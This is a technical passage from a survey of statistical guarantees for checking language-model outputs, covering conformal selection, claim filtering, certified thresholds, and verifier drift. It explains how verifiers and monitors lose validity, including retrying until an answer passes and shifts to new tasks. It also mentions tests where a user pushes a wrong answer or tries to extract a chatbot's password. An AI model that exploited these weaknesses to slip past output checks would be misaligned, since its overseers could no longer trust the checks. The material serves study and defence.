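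*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applied this procedure to language model outputs. The designer chooses a criterion for a good output, labels a set of examples, and uses part of the set to train a small model to predict whether an output meets the criterion. The designer uses the other part, the calibration cases, to convert the model's predictions for new outputs into p-scores, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to them. The FDR stays within its limit if each new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the other new cases in the batch.

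Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with answers from two older models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. The predictor used the generator's own estimate of whether its answer was right and several measures of how closely 20 answers to the same question agreed. An answer counted as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer.

In batches of 500 questions, the average FDR stayed within every limit tested. At a limit of 5%, the method accepted about half of LLaMA's right answers but almost none of OPT's. LLaMA was wrong about a quarter of the time and OPT about half, so OPT's right answers were rarer and harder to pick out. A simpler rule, which accepted an answer whenever the generator's own estimate was at least 1 − α, let the FDR exceed the limits and accepted fewer right answers.

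They also tested the method on machine-written chest X-ray reports. The FDR again stayed within its limits, although the method accepted a smaller share of the good reports than of the good answers on TriviaQA. About 500 labelled examples were enough for useful results on both tasks. A report counted as good if at least 12 of its 14 finding labels matched the radiologist's report, so a hospital that selected reports at an FDR of 1% could still get two wrong findings in many of the "good" ones.

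### One threshold instead of a batch procedure

Conformal Alignment needs a whole batch, and it compares every new output with the calibration set. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) replaces both steps with a single threshold that the designer calculates in advance. For each possible threshold on an uncertainty score, the designer counts the calibration answers that pass and how many of those are wrong, then computes an exact upper confidence limit for the error rate. The designer picks the highest threshold whose limit is within α. For example, if 400 calibration answers pass and 10 of them are wrong, the one-sided 95% limit is about 4.2%, which is low enough for α = 5%.

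COIN bounds the selective error, which is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. With 95% confidence over the choice of calibration set, this share is at most α in the long run, even if outputs arrive one at a time. The guarantee requires that outputs are drawn independently from one population and that the error rate never falls as the threshold rises.

The formal rule also requires every lower threshold to pass. Taken literally, this means COIN never accepts anything at a useful α, because when a threshold lets in only one calibration answer, the upper limit on its error rate is at least 95%. A designer could fix a higher starting point in advance. If the designer simply takes the highest threshold that passes, its low error rate may be due to chance, because many thresholds were tried, and the proof doesn't cover that.

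COIN reportedly retains far more correct answers than Conformal Alignment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, it kept 85% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 36 percentage points more than Conformal Alignment, with the error rate among accepted answers limited to 15%. But the generator was wrong only about 16.5% of the time, so accepting every answer would have nearly met the limit.

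The comparison also counts a trial as retaining no right answers if its test error exceeded the limit. Conformal Alignment limits only the average error, so individual trials can exceed the limit without violating its guarantee. This scoring probably also explains why, for Vicuna-13B at an error limit of 25%, a version of COIN with a looser confidence bound scored 0.92 and the exact version scored 0.79, even though a looser bound can't let in more answers.

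### Keeping the sound claims in an answer

The claim filter in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, and removes those with low scores. A biography with one wrong date can then lose that claim without being rejected as a whole. To set the threshold for removal, the designer takes the highest score of any false claim in each calibration answer, or 0 if the answer has no false claims. With n calibration answers and a tolerance of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these values, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

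The nine calibration values in the p-score example were six zeros, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For a tolerance of 20%, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.5. If the claims in a new answer score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the filter removes only the last claim. If the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, the chance that any false claim remains is at most 20%.

An answer with no claims counts as correct, so the filter can always meet its limit by removing everything. More often it makes the answer less specific. If an answer gives a farm, a town and a state as someone's birthplace, the filter might keep only the state. Mohri and Hashimoto used the filter on GPT-4's output and raised the share of entirely correct answers from 30% to 80% for biographies and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

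The filter can remove far more claims in other settings. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that it kept an average of only 24% of the claims in answers to medical questions when the target was a 90% chance of no false claims. They also note that the 90% is an average over all prompts. Filtered biographies were less reliable when the generator had probably seen little about the subject in training.

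Their first remedy is to improve the score by learning a weighted combination of four confidence scores. They choose the weights to keep more claims after calibration. This raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

Their second remedy lets the guarantee vary from prompt to prompt. The user asks to keep at least 70% of the claims, for example, and the method calculates the probability that the remaining text has no errors. When GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a fixed 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, but lowering the probability to 63% kept almost all of it. These probabilities are calibrated within groups of prompts that the designer lists, such as medical areas. However, a 63% probability leaves a 37% chance that at least one remaining claim is false, which a patient may find unacceptable.

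### Keeping the steps before the first error

Removing individual claims works better for a biography than for an argument. In the five-step solution to Seth's problem, a perfect filter would remove the wrong equation in step 2 and the invented brother in step 4. The remaining text would introduce B as Brooke's age and continue, "Therefore 3B = 24 and B = 8," which is true but does not follow from anything before it.

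Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* that Mohri and Hashimoto only require each claim, taken individually, to follow from the truth. Rubin-Toles and colleagues instead filter claims using a graph of which claims depend on which others.

A simpler approach is to keep everything before the first suspicious step. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, propose a method called CROP for this. A verifier gives each step a risk score, and CROP keeps the steps up to the first one whose score exceeds a threshold λ. The designer chooses the largest λ for which

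(1 + number of calibration solutions with an error in the kept part) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration solutions and α = 5%, up to four can have an error in the part that CROP keeps. Raising λ can only lengthen the kept part, so any error already in it stays there. Because of this, exchangeability is enough to ensure that a new solution has at most a 5% chance of an error in its kept part, however the steps within a solution depend on each other.

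In one example, James has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards, buys 14 grass cards, and wants to know what percentage of his cards are now water cards. The generator correctly finds a starting total of 90 and 32 remaining water cards. It then calculates the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards, and answers 31%. This third step has a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP keeps only the first two steps. A second model continues from there and gets the right answer, 33%.

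A verifier's AUC for single steps doesn't show how well it will work with CROP. If a verifier mistakenly gives a high score to the second of 20 correct steps, CROP discards 19 of them, however good the other scores are. Cheung and colleagues found several cases in which CROP kept shorter parts when it used a verifier with a higher AUC.

CROP and a rule that keeps either the whole solution or none of it were both calibrated to a 5% risk. On GSM8K, CROP kept 81.6% of steps and the other rule kept 77.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a set of arithmetic expressions, CROP kept 97.2% and the other rule kept 95.8%.

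They then gave the kept steps to four models and asked each to finish the problem. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, CROP led to more right answers than the best alternative, which was the question alone, the full solution, or the all-or-nothing rule. The gains in those five ranged from about 1 to 5.5 percentage points, and in the other three CROP was about 1 point worse. The benefit depended heavily on where CROP stopped. For solutions that were originally wrong, the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

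| Where CROP stopped | Compared with the question alone | Compared with the full solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the last correct step | +5.7 | +21.9 |
| Just before the first error | +5.9 | +20.3 |
| After the first error | −20.1 | −1.4 |

Keeping even one wrong step can therefore be much worse than starting again. The 5% limit applies to all solutions together, including those without errors, so the risk is higher for solutions with errors. Risk also tended to be higher for harder problems and the longest solutions. The limit also covers only errors that the labellers marked, so CROP can't protect a user from mistakes the labellers missed.

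### Returning several answers

Another approach is to give the user a set of answers that probably includes an acceptable one. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that samples answers one at a time. It discards those with low quality scores and those that closely resemble an answer already in the set, and it stops when the set's overall score is high enough. The designer calibrates the thresholds for quality, similarity and overall score together on labelled prompts. The share of new prompts that get a set with no acceptable answer is then at most a chosen ε, with, for example, 95% confidence over the random choice of calibration set.

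Quach and colleagues use a simplified case to show how large such a set can get. If each answer independently has a probability p of being right, the program needs log ε / log(1 − p) answers, rounded up. For p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, that is seven answers, of which about five are wrong on average.

The guarantee doesn't show which output is right. This may not matter to a programmer who can run each candidate program against good tests, but a doctor given several versions of an X-ray report has to study the X-ray to choose between them, which is the work the generator was supposed to save. Gui and colleagues raise this objection and select single outputs instead.

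Quach and colleagues tested the method on X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, with at most 20 samples per prompt. The failure rate stayed within its limit on all three tasks. On TriviaQA, stopping rules based on the generator's token probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those from a rule that always took a fixed number of samples. The method can also highlight sentences that are likely to be correct, with a separate limit on the chance that at least one of them is wrong. The highlighted sentences may come from different answers.

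### Sampling only high-scoring answers

In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) object to cutting text after the generator has finished, because the remaining text may be incoherent or unhelpful. Asking a language model to smooth it over can introduce new false claims. Filtering also can't replace a bad answer with a better one that the same generator could have written.

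They instead sample complete answers on the condition that they score well. An external model scores each claim, given the claims before it, and the answer's score is the product of these. Only answers with a score of at least τ can reach the user. Some prompts may have no such answer, so the sampler also includes a fixed response that declines to answer, with a weight β of 0.1 before any filtering. If a share z of the generator's answers pass, the chance of declining is

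β / (β + (1 − β)z).

For 20 sampled answers:

| Answers that pass | Chance of declining | Chance of each passing answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 27% | 12% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0 | 100% | – |

To choose τ, the designer samples and labels 20 answers to every calibration prompt. If six answers to a prompt pass and one of them is wrong, the risk for that prompt is 12%. The designer picks the lowest τ that keeps the average risk, with a small correction for the new prompt, within α. Raising τ can increase the risk by removing a right answer before a wrong one, so the calculation uses each prompt's highest risk at τ or any higher threshold. The guarantee is exact when the sampler chooses from a fixed number of sampled answers in this way. For sampling from the generator's full distribution, it holds only in the limit of many samples per prompt.

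Emmenegger and colleagues compared this method with claim filtering on biographies and MATH problems, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the generator. Both methods met their targets. On MATH, the filter often left incomplete solutions once the correctness target reached 60%. The new method produced complete solutions more often, and when it gave a solution, that solution was more likely to be complete at stricter targets.

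For biographies, a language model judge preferred the new method when it compared only actual answers, but preferred filtering when the average included refusals. The new method's actual answers were also slightly less likely to be entirely correct than the filtered ones. This is possible because a refusal counts as correct. For example, if the sampler declines 60% of prompts and 10% of all responses are wrong, 25% of its actual answers are wrong. The comparison left out the step in which Mohri and Hashimoto use a language model to join the remaining claims into fluent text, so it may understate how readable filtered answers can be.

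Sampling in this way doesn't keep scoring separate from generation, because the verifier influences which answers the user can judge. Unlike tokenwise rejection sampling, the method preserves the relative probabilities of the passing answers to each prompt. But a user who tolerates more errors can't recover the answers that failed.

Selection can also invalidate a score that was calibrated on the generator's ordinary output. When only one of 20 answers to a prompt passes, its chance of reaching the user rises from 5% to 31%, compared with 4.5% for each answer when all 20 pass. Users therefore see more answers that were the only one to score high for their prompt than the calibration set contained. If those answers are wrong more often than others with the same score, the reported probability of error will be too low, and the designer will need to recalibrate it on answers from the new sampler.

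## Working out what a finite calibration set can guarantee

Every guarantee for a score or threshold limits some kind of average, and none covers any particular output. The table compares them. A threshold is certified if a designer has tested it on calibration data and found, at a stated confidence, that it keeps the selective error at or below α. The certificate is the statement of this finding.

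| Score | What the guarantee says | What it averages over | What it assumes | What it leaves open about this output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of error from a bin | With confidence 1 − δ, the bin's true error rate is within a stated margin of the score | Outputs in the bin; the confidence refers to calibration sets | Independent draws from one population | Whether it is riskier than others in its bin |
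| p-score | For a tolerance α fixed beforehand, the chance that any wrong response to a prompt scores α or less is at most α | Prompts and calibration sets | Exchangeable prompts | The chance that it is wrong |
| e-score | The average of 1{error at α}/α is at most 1, however the user picks α | Prompts and calibration sets | Exchangeable prompts | The chance of error at the tolerance the user picked |
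| e-process | If the null is true, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α | Runs for which the null is true | Evidence that doesn't grow on average under the null, which an estimated ratio may violate | The chance that the null is true of this run |
| Certified threshold | With probability at least 1 − δ, the selective error is at most α or the threshold accepts nothing | Accepted outputs; the probability refers to calibration sets | Independent draws from one population | Its own risk, and whether this certificate is one of the failures |

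### One calibration set out of many

Dhillon and colleagues point out that the guarantees for p-scores and e-scores average over calibration sets as well as prompts. A designer usually calibrates only once, so the guarantee may not hold for the particular set they use.

Suppose a p-score ranks each new output against 99 wrong ones, and a user accepts p-scores of at most 0.05. The user then accepts every output with a higher value than the fifth-highest of the 99. If that fifth-highest value is low, the user will accept many wrong outputs. The miss rate averages 5% over calibration sets. But if the outputs are independent and there are no ties, it is above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and above 8% for about 9%.

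Setting a confidence level limits this dependence on luck but requires a stricter threshold. To be 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 5%, the user would have to accept only outputs that score above the second-highest of the 99 values.

### Easy and hard prompts

As with the earlier algebra and geometry answers, an average can hide a group with a much higher error rate. Suppose a threshold accepts 300 answers to easy questions, of which 6 are wrong, and 100 answers to hard questions, of which 34 are wrong. The selective error is 40/400, or 10%, so a certificate for 10% is correct. But for a pupil who asks only hard questions, about a third of the accepted answers will be wrong.

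Ideally the limit would hold for every individual prompt. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) cites proofs by Vovk and by Foygel Barber and colleagues that no method can achieve this exactly from finite data without further assumptions. Rare prompts illustrate the difficulty. If one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a type that the generator always gets wrong, a calibration set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. It then looks just like a set from a population without such prompts. A method that kept the risk low on every prompt in every possible population would have to treat each unfamiliar prompt as one the generator gets wrong, so it would accept almost nothing.

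Ye and colleagues offer a partial remedy called CFC, in which the designer chooses which features of a prompt the guarantee should take into account. Like *Conformal Language Modeling*, CFC samples several answers to a prompt and keeps a set that should contain at least one right answer for, say, 90% of prompts. In CFC, this set consists of the answers with good enough scores.

In their notation, low scores are good. For each calibration prompt, the designer records the best score of any right answer, because the kept set contains a right answer exactly when the threshold is at or above that score. The ordinary method uses the 90th percentile of these recorded scores as a single threshold for all prompts. CFC instead fits a curve that predicts the 90th percentile from the prompt's features, such as the average score of its sampled answers, so harder prompts get looser thresholds. The new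 prompt also enters the fit with a trial score, and the threshold is the highest trial score that stays at or below the fitted curve. This step makes the guarantee hold for a finite calibration set. If the prompts are exchangeable, then

E[f(X) × 1{the set contains a right answer}] / E[f(X)] ≥ 1 − α

for every non-negative weighting f that the designer can build by adding up multiples of the features. If one of the features is 1 for hard prompts and 0 for the rest, f can be that feature, and the formula then says that at least 90% of hard prompts get a set with a right answer.

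Ye and colleagues compared CFC with a single threshold on artificial data, with a target of 90%. Both methods hit the target overall, but in the worst of ten difficulty groups, only 57.4% of prompts got a right answer with the single threshold, compared with 88.7% with CFC. On GSM8K, CFC raised the figure for the worst of five groups from 56.4% to 86.4%. That is still below 90%, but the guarantee didn't cover each difficulty group separately, because the features there were the average verifier score and its square.

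The GSM8K result is less impressive compared with simply returning the best-scoring of the five sampled answers, which gave a right answer for 96.4% of all prompts and 86.5% in the worst group. CFC helped more on TriviaQA. With a target of 80%, the version that keeps every answer within the threshold raised the share of prompts with a right answer from 65.1% to 76.3% in the worse of two groups, while the average set grew from 1.43 to 1.69 answers. A fitted curve without the trial-score step did equally well on TriviaQA.

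CFC's guarantee still averages over calibration sets. A variant, CFC-PAC, lowers α by a margin so that the limit holds for the designer's own calibration set with confidence 1 − δ. But its proof covers only the average over all prompts, so the variant loses CFC's protection for groups. The experiments on artificial data used a δ of 0.90, which gives a confidence of only 10% under the theorem. The margin grows with the square root of log(1/δ), so 90% confidence would require a margin about 4.7 times as large.

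### How many labels a certificate needs

The number of labels that a certified threshold needs follows from the binomial distribution. In the most favourable case, every calibration output that passes the threshold turns out to be right. If the true selective error were above α, the chance of seeing m accepted outputs without a single error would be less than (1 − α)^m. For confidence 1 − δ, the designer needs this to be at most δ:

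m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With α and δ both at 10%, the right-hand side is 21.9, so the designer needs 22 accepted cases. Sadhuka and colleagues use the same formula for false alarms, which is how they get E-valuator's minimum of 59 successful runs.

The figure of 22 applies to a single threshold that the designer fixed before seeing the calibration labels. A designer who tries 20 thresholds has 20 chances of a lucky result. Dividing δ equally among them keeps the total risk at 10%, but each threshold then has to pass at a δ of 0.005, and that takes 51 accepted cases. The minimum rises quickly as the target gets stricter:

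| Target for selective error | One preset threshold | 20 thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11 | 24 |
| 10% | 22 | 51 |
| 5% | 45 | 104 |
| 1% | 230 | 528 |

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* shows how to avoid the larger numbers.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves one bound for a preset list of thresholds, with δ divided among them, and another for a threshold that the designer picks on a separate development set. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The second bound doesn't require dividing δ, because the calibration labels aren't used to pick the threshold. This saves labels if the designer already has spare ones, for example from training the verifier.

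All of these figures are minimums. If a threshold's true selective error is 5%, half the 10% target, 22 accepted cases will be free of errors only 32% of the time. A preset threshold needs 38 accepted cases to pass if one of them is wrong, and 52 if two are wrong. With 20 thresholds, these numbers rise to 72 and 90. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calculates that if 5% of the accepted outputs are wrong, certifying the 10% target with 20 thresholds takes about 195 accepted cases.

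Only accepted outputs count towards the total. If a threshold accepts 40% of outputs, 22 accepted outputs require about 55 labelled outputs, and 51 require about 128. The formula also assumes the outputs are independent, so several answers to the same problem count for less than answers to different problems.

Replacing the exact binomial limit with the textbook normal approximation would save labels but lose the finite-sample guarantee. The approximation adds a multiple of √(r(1 − r)/m) to the observed error rate r. When r is 0, this adds nothing, so the approximation would certify any target after a single right answer. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on verifying models' written reasoning, notes that a normal approximation gives only an asymptotic statement, one that becomes accurate as the sample grows.

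### Certificates from about a hundred problems

Balaji measured the practical effect of these limits on seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The study covers about 37,000 graded traces, which are the models' written solutions. For certification, it used GSM8K, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model and one trace per problem. A program can grade GSM8K automatically, but Balaji kept the sets small to imitate tasks where an expert has to label every answer.

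Of the five signals used as verifiers, one used statistics of the token probabilities, one measured geometric features of the written steps, and one was a linear probe on the model's internal states. The other two decoded the internal states into words and tracked how these changed from step to step. The standard procedure tried up to 20 thresholds with δ at 10% and chose the one that accepted the most outputs while its exact binomial limit stayed within the target. If none passed, it issued no certificate and accepted nothing.

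A target equal to the generator's base error rate is too easy, because accepting everything meets it. Balaji also set targets at three quarters of the base rate, which ranged from about 7% for the most accurate model to 48% for the least accurate. Over 21 combinations of seven models and three main signals, average coverage at these targets was only 5%. In 15 of the 21 combinations, the procedure issued a certificate for at most 10% of the random calibration sets. At a fixed target of 5%, coverage was below 0.1% for every signal. That target requires 104 accepted cases without an error, and four of the seven models had fewer than 104 calibration problems.

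Improving the verifier raises coverage more than changing the bound does. Balaji tried two alternatives to the exact binomial limit, and neither gave higher coverage in any of the 21 combinations. With the easier targets, however, the probe's coverage was 1.8 times that of the token probabilities and 3.3 times that of the main word-decoding signal. Across models, coverage followed the verifier's AUC more closely than the generator's accuracy.

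### Wrong certificates from a valid procedure

A procedure is valid if the chance that it certifies a threshold with a selective error above α is at most δ. That chance counts every calibration set, including those that yield no certificate. A user, however, acts only on certificates that exist. If the procedure issues one with probability P, then

P × (chance that an issued certificate is wrong) ≤ δ,

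so the chance that an issued certificate is wrong is at most δ/P.

With δ = 10%, a procedure that issues a certificate half the time can be wrong in up to 20% of the certificates it issues. If it issues one 10% of the time or less, all of them can be wrong. Balaji gives the extreme example of a procedure that ignores the data. It certifies every output as acceptable 10% of the time and certifies nothing the rest of the time. If the base error rate is above α, every certificate it issues is wrong, but the procedure is still valid because it issues one only 10% of the time.

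To see how far realistic procedures go in this direction, Balaji simulated verifiers whose true selective error is known. Scores followed one bell curve for wrong outputs and another, shifted upwards, for right ones. Each setting had 20,000 random calibration sets. These are four of the results for the standard procedure:

| Base error rate | AUC | Calibration size | Target | Sets that yield a certificate | Failures among all sets | Wrong among issued certificates |
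| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |

The overall failure rate never exceeded 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%, but up to 69% of certificates were wrong. The 69% figure excludes a setting with an even stricter target, where 20,000 attempts produced only two certificates, both wrong.

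The third row shows how this happens. Certifying 8% takes at least 64 accepted cases without an error, out of 154. Any threshold loose enough to accept that many has a true selective error close to the target or above it. Such a threshold can therefore pass only when the calibration set happens to contain unusually few high-scoring errors, which is weak evidence about later outputs.

Most of the wrong certificates were wrong by a small margin. In the settings with enough failures to measure, the median true selective error was 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms. In the last row of the table, it was about 12.2% against a target of 11%. The stated confidence of 90% is still badly misleading for the certificates that are issued, although a user who can tolerate an error of 12.2% may not mind.

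### When batch selection accepts nothing

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which selects outputs from a batch by their p-scores, has its own minimum. Balaji's version ranks outputs only against the n₀ wrong ones in the calibration set, so the lowest possible p-score is 1/(n₀ + 1). The procedure accepts k outputs from a batch of m only if the k-th lowest p-score is at most αk/m. It therefore accepts at least

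m / (α(n₀ + 1))

outputs, or none at all. With 25 wrong calibration outputs and α = 10%, that is 38.5% of the batch.

The user gets some outputs exactly when, for some whole number j, the share of the batch with a p-score of j/(n₀ + 1) or less is at least j/(α(n₀ + 1)). For a batch of 100 and the same 25 wrong calibration outputs, this means that either at least 39 outputs must score higher than all 25, or at least 77 must score higher than at least 24 of them.

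A more accurate generator makes this harder because it produces fewer wrong outputs for calibration and requires a stricter target. Six of the seven models had between 6 and 24 wrong outputs on average. With the target at the base error rate, the procedure accepted nothing in 74% of trials. For Qwen3-8B, it would have had to accept 79 outputs from a batch of 55.

This obstacle depends heavily on how the p-scores are calculated. Counting all calibration prompts, as in the earlier batch example, lowers the smallest possible p-score to 1/(n + 1), where n is the total number of prompts. With 154 prompts and α = 10%, a batch of 100 then needs only 7 outputs that score higher than every wrong calibration output. However, the guarantee then stops holding if the generator starts making more mistakes.

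### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The division of δ among 20 thresholds is the costly part of the standard procedure, and a designer can avoid it by testing thresholds in an order chosen beforehand. Balaji's improved procedure, FS-floor, works as follows:

1. The designer uses training data to fix a list of thresholds, from one that accepts about 2% of outputs to one that accepts everything.
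2. The designer picks a starting point that should accept at least c times the minimum for a single threshold, which is 22 at a 10% target.
3. From there, the designer tests looser and looser thresholds, each at the full δ, and stops at the first that fails.
4. The last threshold that passed is the certified one. If the first test fails, there is no certificate.

The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one in the list, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold loosens.

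The result of the threshold search depends heavily on where it starts. The search fails immediately if it starts at the strictest threshold, as in COIN's formal rule. Starting at exactly the minimum number of accepted cases is also a poor choice, because a single error then ends the search. Balaji chose c by simulation, using the verifier's AUC and the base error rate on training data, and typically chose 3 at the stricter targets. For a 10% target, this means starting at about 66 accepted cases, where a threshold can pass with up to three errors.

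At three quarters of the base error rate, average coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.16, and the share of calibration sets that yielded a certificate rose from 10% to 28%. Coverage improved in all 21 combinations. Testing only the starting threshold gave an average coverage of 0.10, so a designer who wants a simple method can get about half of the gain from one well-chosen threshold.

FS-floor uses more of the permitted failure rate. In the first row of the simulation table, it issued certificates for 85% of calibration sets instead of 56%, but about 6% of the certificates were wrong instead of 0.3%. In the third row, it issued certificates for 12% of sets instead of 0.5%, and about 18% of the certificates were wrong instead of 52%. The overall failure rate stayed at or below 5.5% in every setting.

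More labels help only if the verifier is good enough. In simulations with a base error rate of 16% and a target of 12%, about 200 problems were usually enough to get a certificate for a verifier with an AUC of 0.76, and about 500 were enough to cover half of all outputs. With an AUC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems weren't enough to cover half.

The measurements come from small models on one set of school problems, so the coverage figures may not carry over to stronger generators. The minimum numbers of accepted cases still apply, because they depend only on α, δ and the number of thresholds.

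### What to ask for besides the confidence level

To judge a certified threshold, a user needs to know its coverage, how often the procedure issues a certificate, and how often the issued certificates are wrong. Average coverage alone is ambiguous because 5% could mean that the procedure accepts 5% of outputs for every calibration set, or that it accepts half of them for one set in ten and none for the rest.

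An average error rate can mislead in the same way if it counts a calibration set without a certificate as having zero error. The false discovery rate similarly counts a batch as zero when the user accepts nothing from it.

The designer can estimate coverage and the frequency of certificates by repeatedly splitting the labelled data at random. The same splits give the error rate among outputs accepted under issued certificates, but with small test sets they can't show reliably which certificates are wrong. Identifying the wrong ones takes a simulation with a known error rate, like Balaji's. A simulation can also roughly forecast how often a method will issue a certificate before anyone labels a calibration set. Balaji's forecasts for FS-floor were off by 10 percentage points on average, but they ranked the 21 combinations fairly well. These figures don't apply to a new task or to outputs that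 a system has selected by their scores. In Balaji's tests of both, the error rate among accepted outputs often rose above the target.

The user should also ask how many calibration sets the designer tried. A designer who gets no certificate may collect fresh sets until one passes. The 10% limit then no longer holds, because the designer always ends up with a certificate, and the chance that it is wrong equals the share of issued certificates that are wrong, which is 69% in the last row of the simulation table.

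## Detecting and repairing a score that has stopped being valid

A calibrated score or a certified threshold applies to outputs like those in its calibration set. It can stop being valid if the tasks or models change, the system starts selecting outputs by their scores, or someone searches for outputs that fool the verifier.

### New tasks and new model versions

To test the effect of changing the task, Balaji applied verifiers and thresholds fitted on GSM8K's school mathematics to the same seven models' answers on other benchmarks, which covered science questions, yes-or-no strategy questions, common-sense questions and logic puzzles. The target selective error for each threshold was the model's base error rate on GSM8K.

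There are 72 cases, one for each combination of model, benchmark and verifier. In 45 of them the new task was harder, meaning the model's base error rate on it was above the target. The selective error exceeded the target in 40 of those 45 cases, by up to 28 percentage points, and in none of the 27 cases where the new task was easier.

Accepting every answer would have given almost the same result. It would have exceeded the target error in all 45 harder cases and none of the easier ones, and the verifiers stayed within the target in only five of those harder cases. In the median case, accepted answers were wrong 94% as often as all answers to the new task. At that ratio, if a model gets 40% of the new questions wrong, about 38% of the accepted answers are wrong. Correcting for the new base error rate wouldn't repair such a score, because the correction works only if the verifier still separates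 right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

The easiest sign of a shift to monitor is a change in the share of outputs that the verifier flags, since this requires no labels. But if the verifier scores a new kind of mistake as likely correct, it may flag no more outputs than before, so the designer also needs to label some accepted outputs. Suppose the target is a selective error of 10%, and the designer labels 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs and investigates if 16 or more are wrong. If the true rate is still 10%, the designer will investigate needlessly about 4% of the time. If it has risen to 20%, the designer will investigate about 87% of the time.

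Repeating this check every week would produce more needless investigations. An e-process avoids this problem. The designer starts a running product at 1, multiplies it by 2 for each wrong accepted output and by 8/9 for each right one, and investigates if it reaches 20. As long as the selective error stays at or below 10%, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. At an error rate of 20%, it reaches 20 after roughly 75 labels on average.

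The repair depends on which model changed. If only the verifier changed, the old calibration outputs and their labels are still valid, so the designer can rescore the outputs with the new verifier and refit the calibration without new labels. A new generator makes different mistakes, so recalibration requires new outputs and labels. Providers sometimes update models without notice, but a designer can detect a changed verifier by sending it the same stored outputs every day and comparing the scores.

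### Retrying until an answer passes

Selection can invalidate a score even when the questions, the generator and the verifier stay the same. Suppose the generator always answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and always gets the other 200 wrong. As in the earlier example, the verifier passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If an answer fails, the generator tries again, and the verifier gives a new verdict independent of the earlier ones.

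| Attempts allowed | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Selective error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 760 | 60 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 798 | 102 | 11.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 152 | 16.0% |
| 8 | 800 | 188 | 19% |

A wrong answer has a 0.7 chance of failing each time, so its chance of failing all eight times is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. By then the verifier has passed nearly everything, so the selective error is close to the base error rate of 20%.

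The more attempts an answer takes to pass the verifier, the more likely it is to be wrong. Of the answers that pass at the first attempt, 7.3% are wrong, compared with 52.5% (42 of 80) at the second and 94% at the third. A designer who records the number of attempts can calibrate the score separately for each, and will probably decide to allow only one attempt.

The same eight verdicts would be much more useful if the system collected them all before deciding. If it accepts only answers with at least five passes out of eight, it accepts about 12 of the wrong answers and nearly all the right ones, a selective error of 1.4%. This requires the verdicts to be independent. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, extra verdicts don't help, but retrying also does no harm in this example.

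### The case for checking and regenerating

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) argue that retries can make bad outputs as rare as a designer wants. In their method, n copies of a language model vote on each response, and the generator keeps writing new responses until at least k copies approve one.

Let b be the share of responses that are bad, and let p_b and p_g be the chances that a bad and a good response get at least k approvals. The share of released responses that are bad is then

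b × p_b / (b × p_b + (1 − b) × p_g).

Raising n and k together can make p_b very small while p_g stays high. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as computation increases, provided that the possible output with the highest approval rate is good.

They tested the method on two prompts. In one, GPT-4o-mini solves a mathematics problem and then faces a user who insists on a wrong answer. In the other, a customer tries to get a password out of a chatbot. Watts and Sokol made two predictions for each, one using a single average approval rate for all bad responses and one using a separate rate for each sampled response:

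| Task | Bad with no checks | Predicted, average rate | Predicted, separate rates | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 62% | 15.5% | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Password | 22% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

The predictions are fairly good, although the test seems to be described incorrectly. Watts and Sokol say they required four approvals out of six, but their approval rates give 15.5% and 2.2% only with a threshold of three. A threshold of four would give 3.7% and 0.4%.

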